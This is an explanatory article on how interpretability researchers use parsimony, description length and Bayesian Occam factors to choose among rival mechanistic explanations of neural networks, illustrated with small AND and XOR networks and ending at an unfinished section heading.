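# Parsimony and description length as criteria for choosing among explanations of a neural network

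## Why one network can have several explanations, and what simplicity is asked to settle

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well, so nobody writes down the steps it should follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps, and they regularly find that incompatible accounts of the same network pass the same tests. One proposal is to choose the simplest account, a criterion known as parsimony or Occam's razor. Researchers have measured simplicity by the number of parts in an account, the number of quantities it leaves open to adjustment, and the number of bits needed to write it down. They disagree about whether the simplest account is also more likely to be correct.

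### Inside a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, so it should output "true" only when both are 1. The inputs feed two *neurons*, units that each hold a single number. The first neuron holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second holds 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds their values and subtracts 1, and a total above zero counts as true. For the input (1, 1), the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.55, so the total is 0.05, which counts as true. The other three inputs give −0.45, −0.5 and −1, so the network is right on all four.

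Multipliers such as 0.45 are the network's *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. The neurons' values, which depend on the input, are called *activations*. Neurons that work side by side form a *layer*, and larger networks stack many layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers also contain attention heads, which move information from one word position to another.

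A four-row table can record every input and output of the AND network, but it leaves out the neurons. *Mechanistic* explanations also cover the neurons. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such explanations, in any science, as accounts of a system's parts, how they act on one another, and the organisation that lets them produce the phenomenon. Such an account helps predict what would happen if someone altered a part.

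We cannot tell from a network's behaviour alone what its parts are doing. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. All thirty reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

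Listing every weight and operation in a network always gives a correct explanation of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and grants that it is valid, causal and falsifiable. But it is enormously complex, and nobody learns much from it. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one can describe any network as a single step that turns the input into the output. Useful explanations lie somewhere between these two, so choosing one involves some preference about length even before rival explanations are compared.

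### What an explanation claims, and how researchers test it

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the places in the network that carry it out. The "where" is usually a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections said to produce a given behaviour. If the AND network had a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, the circuit for AND would not include it.

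A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal. Pushing a language model's activations along a certain direction makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. They add that finding one such direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

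A *mapping* is a rule that matches states of the network to the algorithm's variables. For the AND network, one such rule is "the first input is true whenever the first neuron holds more than 0.25".

Researchers disagree about whether single neurons or directions across many neurons are the better unit for explaining a network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The dispute matters for parsimony because the number of parts in an explanation depends on whether each part is a neuron or a direction.

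*Ablation* tests a part by removing it, often by setting its activation to zero. If the second neuron of the AND network is set to zero, the total never rises above −0.5 and the output is always false, so the network needs that neuron. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a larger case from the company Goodfire. A language model given a riddle about *The Lion King* correctly outputs "Scar", but it outputs "Simba" when the experimenters remove a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

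In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a source input, records a neuron's activation, then runs the network on a base input and overwrites the same neuron with the recorded value. The experimenter makes the matching swap in the algorithm, and the two outputs should agree. In the natural account of the AND network, the first neuron carries the first input, the second neuron carries the second, and the output combines them. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first neuron gives the algorithm two true inputs, so it outputs true. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as false. Across all 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two neurons), the outputs disagree in six, so the account scores 81.25%.

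*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does, either in its outputs alone or in its internal steps as well. The natural account of the AND network is perfectly faithful in outputs but only 81.25% faithful under swaps, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Ablation and interchange can also give different results. In a small pilot on ten capital-city questions, Yavuz set twelve neurons to zero and cut the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%. Overwriting the same neurons with their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The ablation had removed something the model relied on, but it didn't show that the neurons had anything to do with Paris or Stockholm in particular.

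### Two accounts with the same score

A low score may result from how the algorithm's variables are mapped to the network, rather than from the algorithm itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second AND network in which each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, as if the pair had been rotated by 20 degrees. The algorithm fails the interchange test when each input is matched to one neuron, but it passes every time if the experimenter rotates the activations back before swapping them. Allowing more mappings saved a good explanation here, but it can also let rival explanations pass.

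Méloux and colleagues show this with XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1, checks whether they are not both 1, and returns true if both checks succeed. The "not both" check matched the middle neuron of the first layer, and the "at least one" check matched both the first and the third. Both placements had a perfect interchange score. A longer algorithm also had a perfect score. It computes the answer in the second layer and then redundantly combines it with the "at least one" check.

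This is *non-identifiability*, meaning that two or more incompatible explanations pass the accepted tests. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could determine its value uniquely. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. Some of the explanations they list don't seem to be real rivals. Two of the formulas, for example, amount to "not both, and at least one" and "it is not the case that both or neither", which mean the same thing. But the two placements of the "at least one" check do conflict, and exhaustive searches of very small networks find many such conflicts.

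The problem lies partly in the test, which scores each placement by swapping only the neurons that the account names, so it doesn't penalize an account for neurons it ignores. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify what it leaves out. That standard might distinguish the two placements, which counting parts can't do because both accounts have the same number of parts.

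A preference for fewer parts is better suited to ruling out the longer XOR algorithm or an explanation with an idle variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* notes that adding a variable with no effect on the output to any faithful explanation gives another faithful explanation. It also notes that re-expressing a variable in different coordinates preserves faithfulness, but this leaves the number of variables unchanged, so counting them can't decide between the two versions.

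*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces non-identifiability to two sources. In *underspecification*, the evidence is not enough to choose among the models that fit it. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that would each produce the behaviour alone. The paper recommends restrictions such as minimality for the first and more targeted interventions for the second. This seems right, and it limits what parsimony can do. If two neurons each perform the "at least one" check, an explanation that mentions only one of them is shorter because it omits the other.

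Language models show the same pattern. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that pick the right name to finish a sentence about two people. They found two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289, that share only 96. Each does the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. The first is about a tenth smaller, but it is hard to see why that alone should make it the true explanation. Méloux and colleagues raise the same doubt about dismissing an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

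### Bits and code length

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Naming one neuron out of eight takes three such choices, or three bits, and naming one out of 1,024 takes ten. When the options are not equally likely, a good code gives shorter labels to the more common ones. The ideal label length for an option with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. Suppose four features occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for labels of equal length.

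The *description length* of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. Minimum description length is a rule that uses this quantity to choose between hypotheses. Code lengths also correspond to probabilities, so an explanation ten bits longer than another is in effect about a thousand times less probable under that code before any evidence comes in.

The choice of code is therefore a substantive assumption. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) discusses the best-known version, Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, in which a program's probability falls exponentially with its length. The main limitation the paper gives is that the theory depends on the programming language, since on finite data someone could choose a language that produces any simplicity ranking they want.

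### Describing the data and describing the network

Much of the discussion of simplicity in machine learning is about why networks generalize, not how to choose among explanations of a network. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well, which classical theory gave no reason to expect. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys the proposed reasons and finds that they share an appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit. These accounts treat the network as a description of its training data.

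*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation of a network as a compressed stand-in, which should give correct answers to a chosen set of questions about the network.

How well a network compresses its data need not match how briefly the network can be explained. The AND network has seven adjustable numbers: four input weights, two output weights and the 1 that it subtracts. At 32 bits each, they take 224 bits, while the four answers it had to learn take only four bits. The network is therefore a very poor summary of its data, yet one sentence is enough to explain roughly how it works. Conversely, a language model could be far smaller than the text it learned from and still have no explanation much shorter than its list of weights.

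Even if training favours simple functions, this gives simple explanations an initial advantage only when networks also compute those functions by simple internal steps. The thirty networks studied by He and colleagues give a small reason for doubt, since all of them learned the same simple function but differed in how many neurons carried it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* finds a gap even in the link between simplicity and success on new data. Classical theory proves this link for the simplicity of a whole class of models, but the newer accounts, which concern the simplicity of individual models, have no such proof.

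### A sign of truth or a convenience

"Prefer the simpler explanation" can mean two things. One is that simplicity is a sign of truth, so if two explanations pass the same tests, the simpler one is more likely to match the steps the network carries out. This reading fits what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the field's scientific realism, its aim of finding the one true algorithm.

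A preference for simplicity can also be a matter of convenience for the reader. A short account is easier to remember and check, and one can value it for those reasons without believing that it describes how the network works. A subway map, for example, is easier to use than a survey map partly because it distorts distances. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude to constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that scientists may accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly, without believing what it says about things they cannot observe.

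The two readings need different evidence. If simplicity is a sign of truth, the simpler of two equally well-tested accounts should be correct more often than the other in networks whose workings researchers already know. It should also hold up better under interventions that nobody used in choosing it. If simplicity is a convenience, the relevant evidence is whether people understand the shorter account faster and make fewer mistakes when they use it to predict what the network will do.

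## Measuring an explanation's simplicity by its parts and by its bits

*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of entities in an explanation, *conciseness* is its description length in bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Lower is better on all three, but they can rank the same explanations differently.

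### Counting parts

Researchers usually count an explanation's parts by the size of its circuit, either in nodes (such as neurons or attention heads) or in edges (the connections between them). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the literature generally treats smaller circuits as more interpretable. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, counts the edges that each circuit retains. It also substitutes a random set of the same number of edges, to check that the circuit works because of which edges it has rather than how many.

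"Smallest" can mean several things here. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a circuit with three parts, v1, v2 and v3, that stops working if any one of them is removed but works perfectly if v2 and v3 are removed together. Cancellation could cause this. Suppose v1 carries the right answer, v2 adds 1 to it and v3 subtracts 1. Removing only v2 or only v3 makes the total off by 1, but removing both leaves it correct. The full circuit is smallest in the sense that no single part can be removed. A stricter standard, *cardinal minimality*, requires the fewest parts of any faithful circuit, and v1 alone would meet it. Checking this by brute force means trying every combination of parts, and 20 parts have more than a million combinations. If the network really does add 1 and subtract it again, v1 alone is shorter only because it omits those steps, as with the duplicated XOR check.

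One can also count distinct *kinds* of part. For example, eight copies of a single five-gate unit can form a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. The circuit has forty gates, but a description needs to specify only the unit and how its copies connect. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) measure complexity this way, counting the wiring diagram and each distinct part once, however often the part appears. This favours explanations in which the same mechanism recurs in several places.

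Another measure, called *sparsity* or L0, counts only the parts that are active on a given input. It is the natural measure for a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to weights. Its method splits a language model's weights into components and aims to have as few of them as possible affect the output on any given input. By this measure, an explanation with thousands of components can still be simple if only a few matter on each input.

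This count is flawed because a bigger dictionary can always improve it. For example, an explanation of XOR could have four features, one for each possible pair of inputs. It would be as sparse as possible, with exactly one feature active at a time, but it would be a lookup table.

All of these counts depend on what is treated as one part. *Evaluating Explanations* warns that this is often unclear, and that a count treats an intricate object the same as a trivial one. A worked example from Gauderis and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their model takes 64 input features and produces scores for two animals and two colours. They assign 8 bits to each weight and 16 bits to each box or wire in the diagram, and compare three ways of describing the model.

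| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix from inputs to scores | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour pathways that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the colour pathway cut loose from that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The single matrix has the fewest boxes and wires, but the separated pathways take the fewest bits to describe. Gauderis and colleagues call their encoding naive and say that the exact number of bits assigned to each item matters less than which description is shorter. That is right for the two lower rows, since the last has fewer weights, boxes and wires. But the single matrix becomes the shortest description of all once a box or wire takes 75 bits or more.

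### Two-part codes

Minimum description length rests on the idea that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four 0s for every 1, a regularity that shortens its description to roughly 7,200 bits.

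The rule in its basic form is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D once the hypothesis is known. Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. H is a formula for the time, and the second part records how far each measured time departs from the formula. A formula with more terms fits better, which shortens the second part and lengthens the first. The total is lowest somewhere in between.

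The second part is easy to define, because a hypothesis that gives the data probability P(D|H) yields a code of −log₂ P(D|H) bits. The first part is harder. Its length depends on the choice of code, and Grünwald warns that the whole procedure therefore risks becoming arbitrary. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes this choice as an implicit prior, a judgement about which hypotheses are simple. (Bayesian statistics has its own version of the trade-off, the Occam factor, which penalises a hypothesis for spreading its probability over settings that do not fit.)

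*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) gives a code for networks. Each weight is written as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. A whole number with *d* binary digits takes 2*d* + 1 bits, so the weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. In this code, the seven numbers of the AND network described earlier take 81 bits instead of 224. Its weights of 0.05, or 1/20, take 15 bits each, while a weight of 1 takes 7. Lan and colleagues stress that a small weight can take more bits than a larger one, since standard training methods penalise large weights on the assumption that small ones are simpler.

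The code made a practical difference in their experiment. They built by hand a network that handles any string of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The best network they trained on the task first failed at 73 of each. The hand-built network was at an optimum when the penalty was its length in bits, but not under the standard training objectives, with or without penalties on weight size.

In that experiment, the network is the hypothesis and the strings are the data. To explain the network itself, Gauderis and colleagues instead take its fixed behaviour as D and the explanation as H. L(H) is the complexity of the explanation, and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network.

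The AND network shows how much depends on what goes into D. If D is just the four outputs, the natural account (one neuron for each input) gets them all right and needs no correction. If D is the outcomes of the 32 swaps, the account gets six of them wrong. The correction must give the number of errors, which takes about 5 bits, and identify which six outcomes are wrong out of 906,192 possible sets, which takes about 20. That makes about 25 bits, compared with 32 for listing the outcomes with no explanation. The natural account therefore shortens the description of this data only if the account itself can be stated in fewer than about seven bits.

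### The shortest explanation at a fixed level of faithfulness

Nobody would reject the natural account for that reason. The sum of the two lengths gives an odd result here because statisticians designed it to decide how much detail to believe when measurements are few and noisy, as with the falling object, and nobody knows in advance which variations are real. A trained network doesn't have this uncertainty. Its weights are known, its activations follow from its inputs, and an experimenter can run as many swaps as time allows, so any disagreement between the explanation and the network is an error in the explanation.

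Gauderis and colleagues conclude that the two terms can come apart. Instead of minimising the sum, they minimise the explanation's length subject to a limit on its error:

minimise L(H), subject to *d*(network, H) ≤ ε.

Here *d* measures the distance between what the network does and what someone could reconstruct from the explanation, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. Gauderis and colleagues apply this limit to every component the explanation covers, to rule out explanations that get only the final output right. *MechRL* uses a simpler version of the same logic. Because faithfulness and size trade off against each other, it compares circuits at matched faithfulness and selects the smaller one.

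The theory of Kolmogorov complexity offers an older precedent. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) observes that, in that theory, a hypothesis that allows only the observed data always achieves the minimal sum, because the first part of the description then contains everything and the second is empty. The counterpart for a network would be the "straightforward explanation", which lists every weight. The remedy is to look for a description whose total length is almost as short as possible and whose first part is simple. This limits total length instead of error, but it also serves to keep the hypothesis from merely restating the data.

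The constrained form still requires judgement. Ordinary MDL counts a bit of explanation the same as a bit of correction, but here the researcher chooses ε, and that choice can change which explanation wins. The natural account of the AND network predicts 81.25% of swaps, so it qualifies if the requirement is 80%, but at 85% a longer explanation has to replace it. The researcher also chooses *d*, including whether it covers only ordinary inputs or interventions as well. For a language model, nobody can run every possible input, so the measured faithfulness is an estimate from a sample even if the network has no noise.

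### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. It seems a natural measure to settle on, because a general-purpose programming language can express any pattern a computer could exploit. *Meaningful Information* shows that it is itself a kind of two-part code, in which the first part specifies a machine and the second is the program that makes this machine print the object.

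One drawback of measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program is that no program can find the shortest program for every object. Lan and colleagues describe the standard workaround, which is to use a weaker language in which the lengths are computable. Grünwald says that some regular data will then look irregular.

The other drawback, which also limits Solomonoff's theory, is that description length depends on the programming language, and this directly affects the choice between explanations. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that computes it. Every mechanism for XOR computes the same function, so this length is the same for all of them and can't be used to choose between them. Comparing two mechanisms requires writing each one out, and the length of each description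 then depends on the vocabulary used.

Suppose one explanation of a network says that it computes XOR as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and another says that it computes XOR as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). If the available gates are AND, OR and NOT, the first explanation takes four gates and the second takes five, so the first is simpler. Now suppose the only gates are OR and "x and not y". The second explanation takes three gates: "A and not B", "B and not A", and an OR to join them. The first still takes four, because A AND B has to be built from two of the new gates, as "A and not (A and not B)". The second explanation is now simpler, although the network is the same.

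The second vocabulary can't express NOT, so one could object that it was chosen to favor one explanation. Adding a constant input of 1 fixes the omission without changing either count. It might be better to base the vocabulary on what the network's neurons can compute. A single neuron that switches on above a threshold can compute AND (when A + B exceeds 1.5), OR (when A + B exceeds 0.5) or "A and not B" (when A − B exceeds 0.5). If each of these counts as one gate, the explanations tie at three gates each.

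The usual reply to worries of this kind is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages P and Q there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c,

where K_P(x) is the complexity of *x* in language P. The reason is that anyone can run a P program in Q by first supplying an interpreter for P, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program does. The gates have a small-scale version of this. Someone with AND, OR and NOT can switch to the other vocabulary by defining "x and not y" once, at a cost of two gates. In a description with thousands of gates, two more would hardly matter. But the rival accounts of XOR differ by a single gate, so the definition alone costs more than the difference between them.

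The same thing can happen with programs. Suppose that the shortest programs for two explanations take 120 and 150 bits in one language, and that *c* is 1,000 bits. In another language either length could change by up to 1,000 bits, so the order could easily flip, even though a 30-bit advantage corresponds to odds of about a billion to one. The theorem guarantees the order only when the two lengths differ by more than 2*c*, here 2,000 bits.

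Grünwald makes the general point that the theorem is little help with small samples, where the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Explanations of single behaviours are usually short enough for this to be a problem. Descriptions of a whole language model might differ by millions of bits, so comparing them is much safer.

Another response is to avoid writing the hypothesis down. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) uses *prequential* coding, in which a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a learning program. The sender encodes each new data point using the program's current predictions, and then both copies learn from it. The total number of bits measures how hard the data were to learn, with no L(H) term. But this method also involves a choice, because the total depends on the learning program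 and the order of the data. It is also a poor way to pick an explanation, because it produces no stated hypothesis to read.

### Describing the network or the network with its data

So far D has been the network's behaviour, but we have not said on which inputs, or whether the description should include the data. This issue came up in a forum discussion of *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda built around sparse autoencoders. *Sparsify* argues for them partly because they give shorter descriptions. Another researcher, Erik Jenner, doubted this because a sparse autoencoder adds a large dictionary and loses some accuracy, so as a description of the network alone it is longer than a plain list of neurons.

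Sharkey, in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, accepts that last point but argues that an explanation should describe the network together with its dataset, rather than the network alone. This is because networks can pack many computations into the same neurons and carry out different ones depending on the features in the input. The network and dataset together are much larger than the network, so a description of them can be longer than the list of weights and still be a compression. Describing both together also gives a reason to reject a dictionary with one feature per data point, since that description would grow as fast as the dataset. With a good dictionary, a new sentence could be described as a new combination of circuits already in the description.

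Jenner replied that the argument relies on the undefined words "parts", "active" and "compress". Much of the argument seemed to Jenner to depend on which parts a description may use. If any program counts as a description, sparse autoencoders are unlikely to be competitive with the shortest programs. Ryan Greenblatt questioned the size of the combined object. Developers train language models on perhaps 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so adding the dataset should enlarge the object only by a constant factor. Sharkey thought the sizes multiply, because each piece of data interacts with the weights to produce its own activations.

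For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, adding gives 21 billion items, while multiplying gives 20 billion billion. Adding, as Greenblatt does, seems right if any program is allowed, because a short program can regenerate every activation by running the network on the data. Sharkey's figure needs a rule against descriptions that say "run the network". The rule is reasonable, because such a description explains nothing, but it restricts the description language, and Jenner's complaint was that nobody had said what the restrictions were. The question was still open two years later, when a paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, had a section headed "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

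Greenblatt also asked how long the shortest description would be in absolute terms, and suggested that a full description of a ten-terabyte model might take about ten terabytes. Sharkey found this reasonable, and replied that AI systems could do most of the work of handling such a long description and that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its intended use.

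## Free parameters and the Bayesian Occam factor

Two explanations of a network can have the same number of parts but differ in how much they had to be adjusted to fit it. A *free parameter* is a quantity that an explanation leaves open and that a researcher sets by fitting the explanation to the network. Bayesian statistics penalizes such adjustments without assuming in advance that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. The standard account is David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), which builds on earlier work by Gull and Skilling.

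### Averaging over the settings that do not fit

MacKay separates fitting a model from comparing it with other models. To fit a model, one looks for the parameter values that best match the data. To compare models, one asks how probable each model made the data before anyone had fitted it. That probability is the model's *evidence*. For a model H with one parameter *w*, it is

P(D|H) = ∫ P(D|w, H) P(w|H) d*w*.

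The first term in the integral is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data at a given setting of *w*. The second is the *prior*, the plausibility of that setting before seeing the data. The integral therefore averages the likelihood over every setting the model allows, weighted by the prior, including settings that fit the data poorly. If two models were equally plausible before seeing the data, the ratio of their evidences, known as the *Bayes factor*, gives the odds between them afterward.

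Usually only a narrow range of settings fits. Suppose the prior is spread evenly over a range of width Δ₀w, and the settings that fit have a width of Δw. The integral is then roughly

P(D|H) ≈ P(D|w_best, H) × Δw/Δ₀w.

The ratio on the right is the *Occam factor*. MacKay suggests picturing the model as a collection of equivalent submodels, only one of which fits the data, so the factor is one divided by the number of submodels. With several independent parameters the ratios multiply, which is why models with many parameters tend to do badly in the comparison.

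But the factor depends on how precisely each parameter must be set, not just on how many there are. A dial that works only within one degree of a full circle carries a penalty of log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits, while one that works anywhere in half the circle carries a penalty of one bit. A hypothesis with nothing to adjust carries no penalty, however long it is. MacKay also stresses that the factor is unrelated to how much computing a model needs. Because it measures plausibility, it fits the view that simplicity is a sign of truth, though simplicity here means a lack of flexibility, not brevity.

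*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares two laws for the position of a falling object. The simpler law has two unknowns, a starting speed and an acceleration. The other adds a third term that lets the acceleration change with time. After four measurements, the simpler law is favored by a factor of about 120. Most of that comes from the third measurement, which the simpler law predicts about 18 times better. By then, the first two measurements have nearly fixed its two unknowns, while the other law still allows a wide range of positions.

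The result depends heavily on the prior. Fowlie's prior allowed the extra term a wide range of values, as might suit a fluttering sheet of paper. If the prior instead confines the term to values near zero, as it should for a possible drift in the strength of gravity, the two laws make almost the same predictions. The Bayes factor is then close to one, so the more complex law is barely penalized for its extra parameter.

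Some experimental results suggest that the penalty helps identify models that generalize well. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay compared a hundred neural networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem. The networks with the greatest Bayesian evidence generally made the smallest errors on new data, but the networks that fitted the training data best did not. This agreement was much poorer when MacKay used an unsuitable prior that pulled all the weights toward zero at the same rate. However, MacKay was comparing networks as hypotheses about data, not explanations of how a network works.

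### Two shortcuts

The integral is often hard to compute, so statisticians use approximations that need only the best fit and a count of parameters. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC selects the model with the largest ln L − *k*, where L is the best-fit likelihood and *k* is the number of free parameters. BIC selects the model with the largest ln L − ½*k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of observations.

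The BIC penalty keeps only the part of the Occam factor that grows with sample size. As independent observations accumulate, the range of settings that fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so each parameter multiplies the evidence by roughly 1/√*n*. The width of the prior also matters, but its effect does not grow with *n*, so *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) leaves it out for large samples. The proof assumes independent observations from a single distribution, linear models within a standard family, and a prior that does not rule out any setting of a model's parameters.

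AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source, not how probable the model is. Its fixed penalty per parameter assumes a large sample and candidate models that are reasonably close to the truth. Schwarz noted that BIC favors small models more strongly than AIC does once there are eight or more observations.

Both shortcuts are unreliable for neural networks. Many different weight settings can produce the same function, so the settings that fit do not form a single, well-defined peak. Some researchers therefore replace the parameter count with an estimate of the local learning coefficient. Interventions are also a problem because they are not independent draws. The small AND network described earlier allows exactly 32 swaps, and repeating one provides no new information.

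### Interventions as data and mappings as parameters

To use the evidence on explanations of a network, let D be the results of a set of interventions and let H be an algorithm that the network is supposed to carry out. The free parameters are mostly in the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the neurons, and the algorithm itself often has none. In the AND network whose neurons mix the two inputs, for example, the algorithm is just "combine the first input with the second", but the experimenter has to find the 20-degree rotation that matches its variables to the neurons.

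The right choice of likelihood is less obvious. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network's response to a fixed input and a fixed intervention is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from how the experimenter samples inputs and interventions. Bayesians usually answer that probabilities describe ignorance, whatever its cause. Fowlie gives the example of a program that prints the 10,000th binary digit of pi. The program is deterministic, but someone who has not worked out the digit can only give odds. By the same reasoning, the likelihood of an explanation is the probability that someone who knew only the explanation would assign to the observed results.

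The complete list of weights predicts the result of every swap with certainty and leaves no parameters to fit, so no hypothesis can have greater evidence. The Occam factor can therefore rank abstract explanations against one another, but it cannot justify choosing one of them over the full list.

The natural account of the first AND network, with one neuron for each input, correctly predicts 26 of the 32 swaps, for example. If it allowed no errors, the results would have probability zero, so we assume that it errs at some unknown rate. At the best-fitting rate, 6 in 32, the results have a probability of about 2^−22.3. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, the probability is 2^−24.8. The penalty for leaving the error rate free is therefore about 2.5 bits, which matches Schwarz's formula for one parameter and 32 observations.

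The total of 24.8 bits equals the length of the correction calculated earlier for this account. The two match because code lengths correspond to probabilities, so greater evidence is equivalent to a shorter message. For this reason, MacKay saw no advantage in minimum description length and recommended approximating the evidence directly.

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses on the same data, but interchange tests usually swap different neurons for different accounts. An account with no internal variables can't fail such a test because it specifies no neurons to swap. A fair comparison needs a common list of interventions, with every account assigning a probability to each outcome. An account that makes no prediction for an intervention could assign equal probability to two outcomes, which adds one bit to the code length of the data each time.

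### The price of choosing a mapping afterwards

Suppose two research groups propose different algorithms for the same network and test them on the same 32 swaps, each with two possible outcomes. The first group chose one mapping in advance, and that mapping predicts every result. The second group allowed 1,000 mappings, considered them equally likely, and found one that also predicts every result. The other 999 predict no better than chance.

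The results had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis. They had a probability of about 1/1,000 under the second, because only one of its thousand mappings led to them (the chance that another mapping would have matched all 32 results by luck is negligible). The difference in log probability is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the two algorithms started out equally plausible, the odds are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of the one with the mapping fixed beforehand.

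Ten bits is a large penalty when both accounts are perfect, but a small difference in accuracy can outweigh it. If both groups allow for a 1% error rate, each swap that one account gets wrong and the other gets right shifts the comparison by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. Two such misses by the first group would put the second ahead.

The second group might try to avoid the ten-bit penalty by claiming that its hypothesis had always been "mapping number 417", with nothing left to adjust. MacKay discusses an extreme version of this move, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. It states that the data will be exactly what they turned out to be. Its evidence is enormous, but there is one such hypothesis for every possible dataset, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. Mapping 417 is likewise one of 1,000 mappings, so its low prior probability restores the ten-bit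 penalty.

Description length can also enter a Bayesian comparison a second time, through the prior. MacKay mentions a 1982 study of ancient stone circles in which Patrick and Wallace set the prior probabilities of rival theories by the lengths of computer programs. This penalizes long hypotheses before any data come in, separately from the Occam factor. MacKay leaves this penalty out, arguing that the Occam factor will outweigh it when data are plentiful.

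The number 1,000 is open to dispute. The penalty would be 3.3 bits if the second group had good reason to look only at ten mappings in one layer, but about 20 bits if, as a critic might insist, the group would have accepted any of a million. There is no agreed list of the mappings a researcher might reasonably have tried, and the groups have an incentive to understate how many they considered.

### What an even prior over mappings favours

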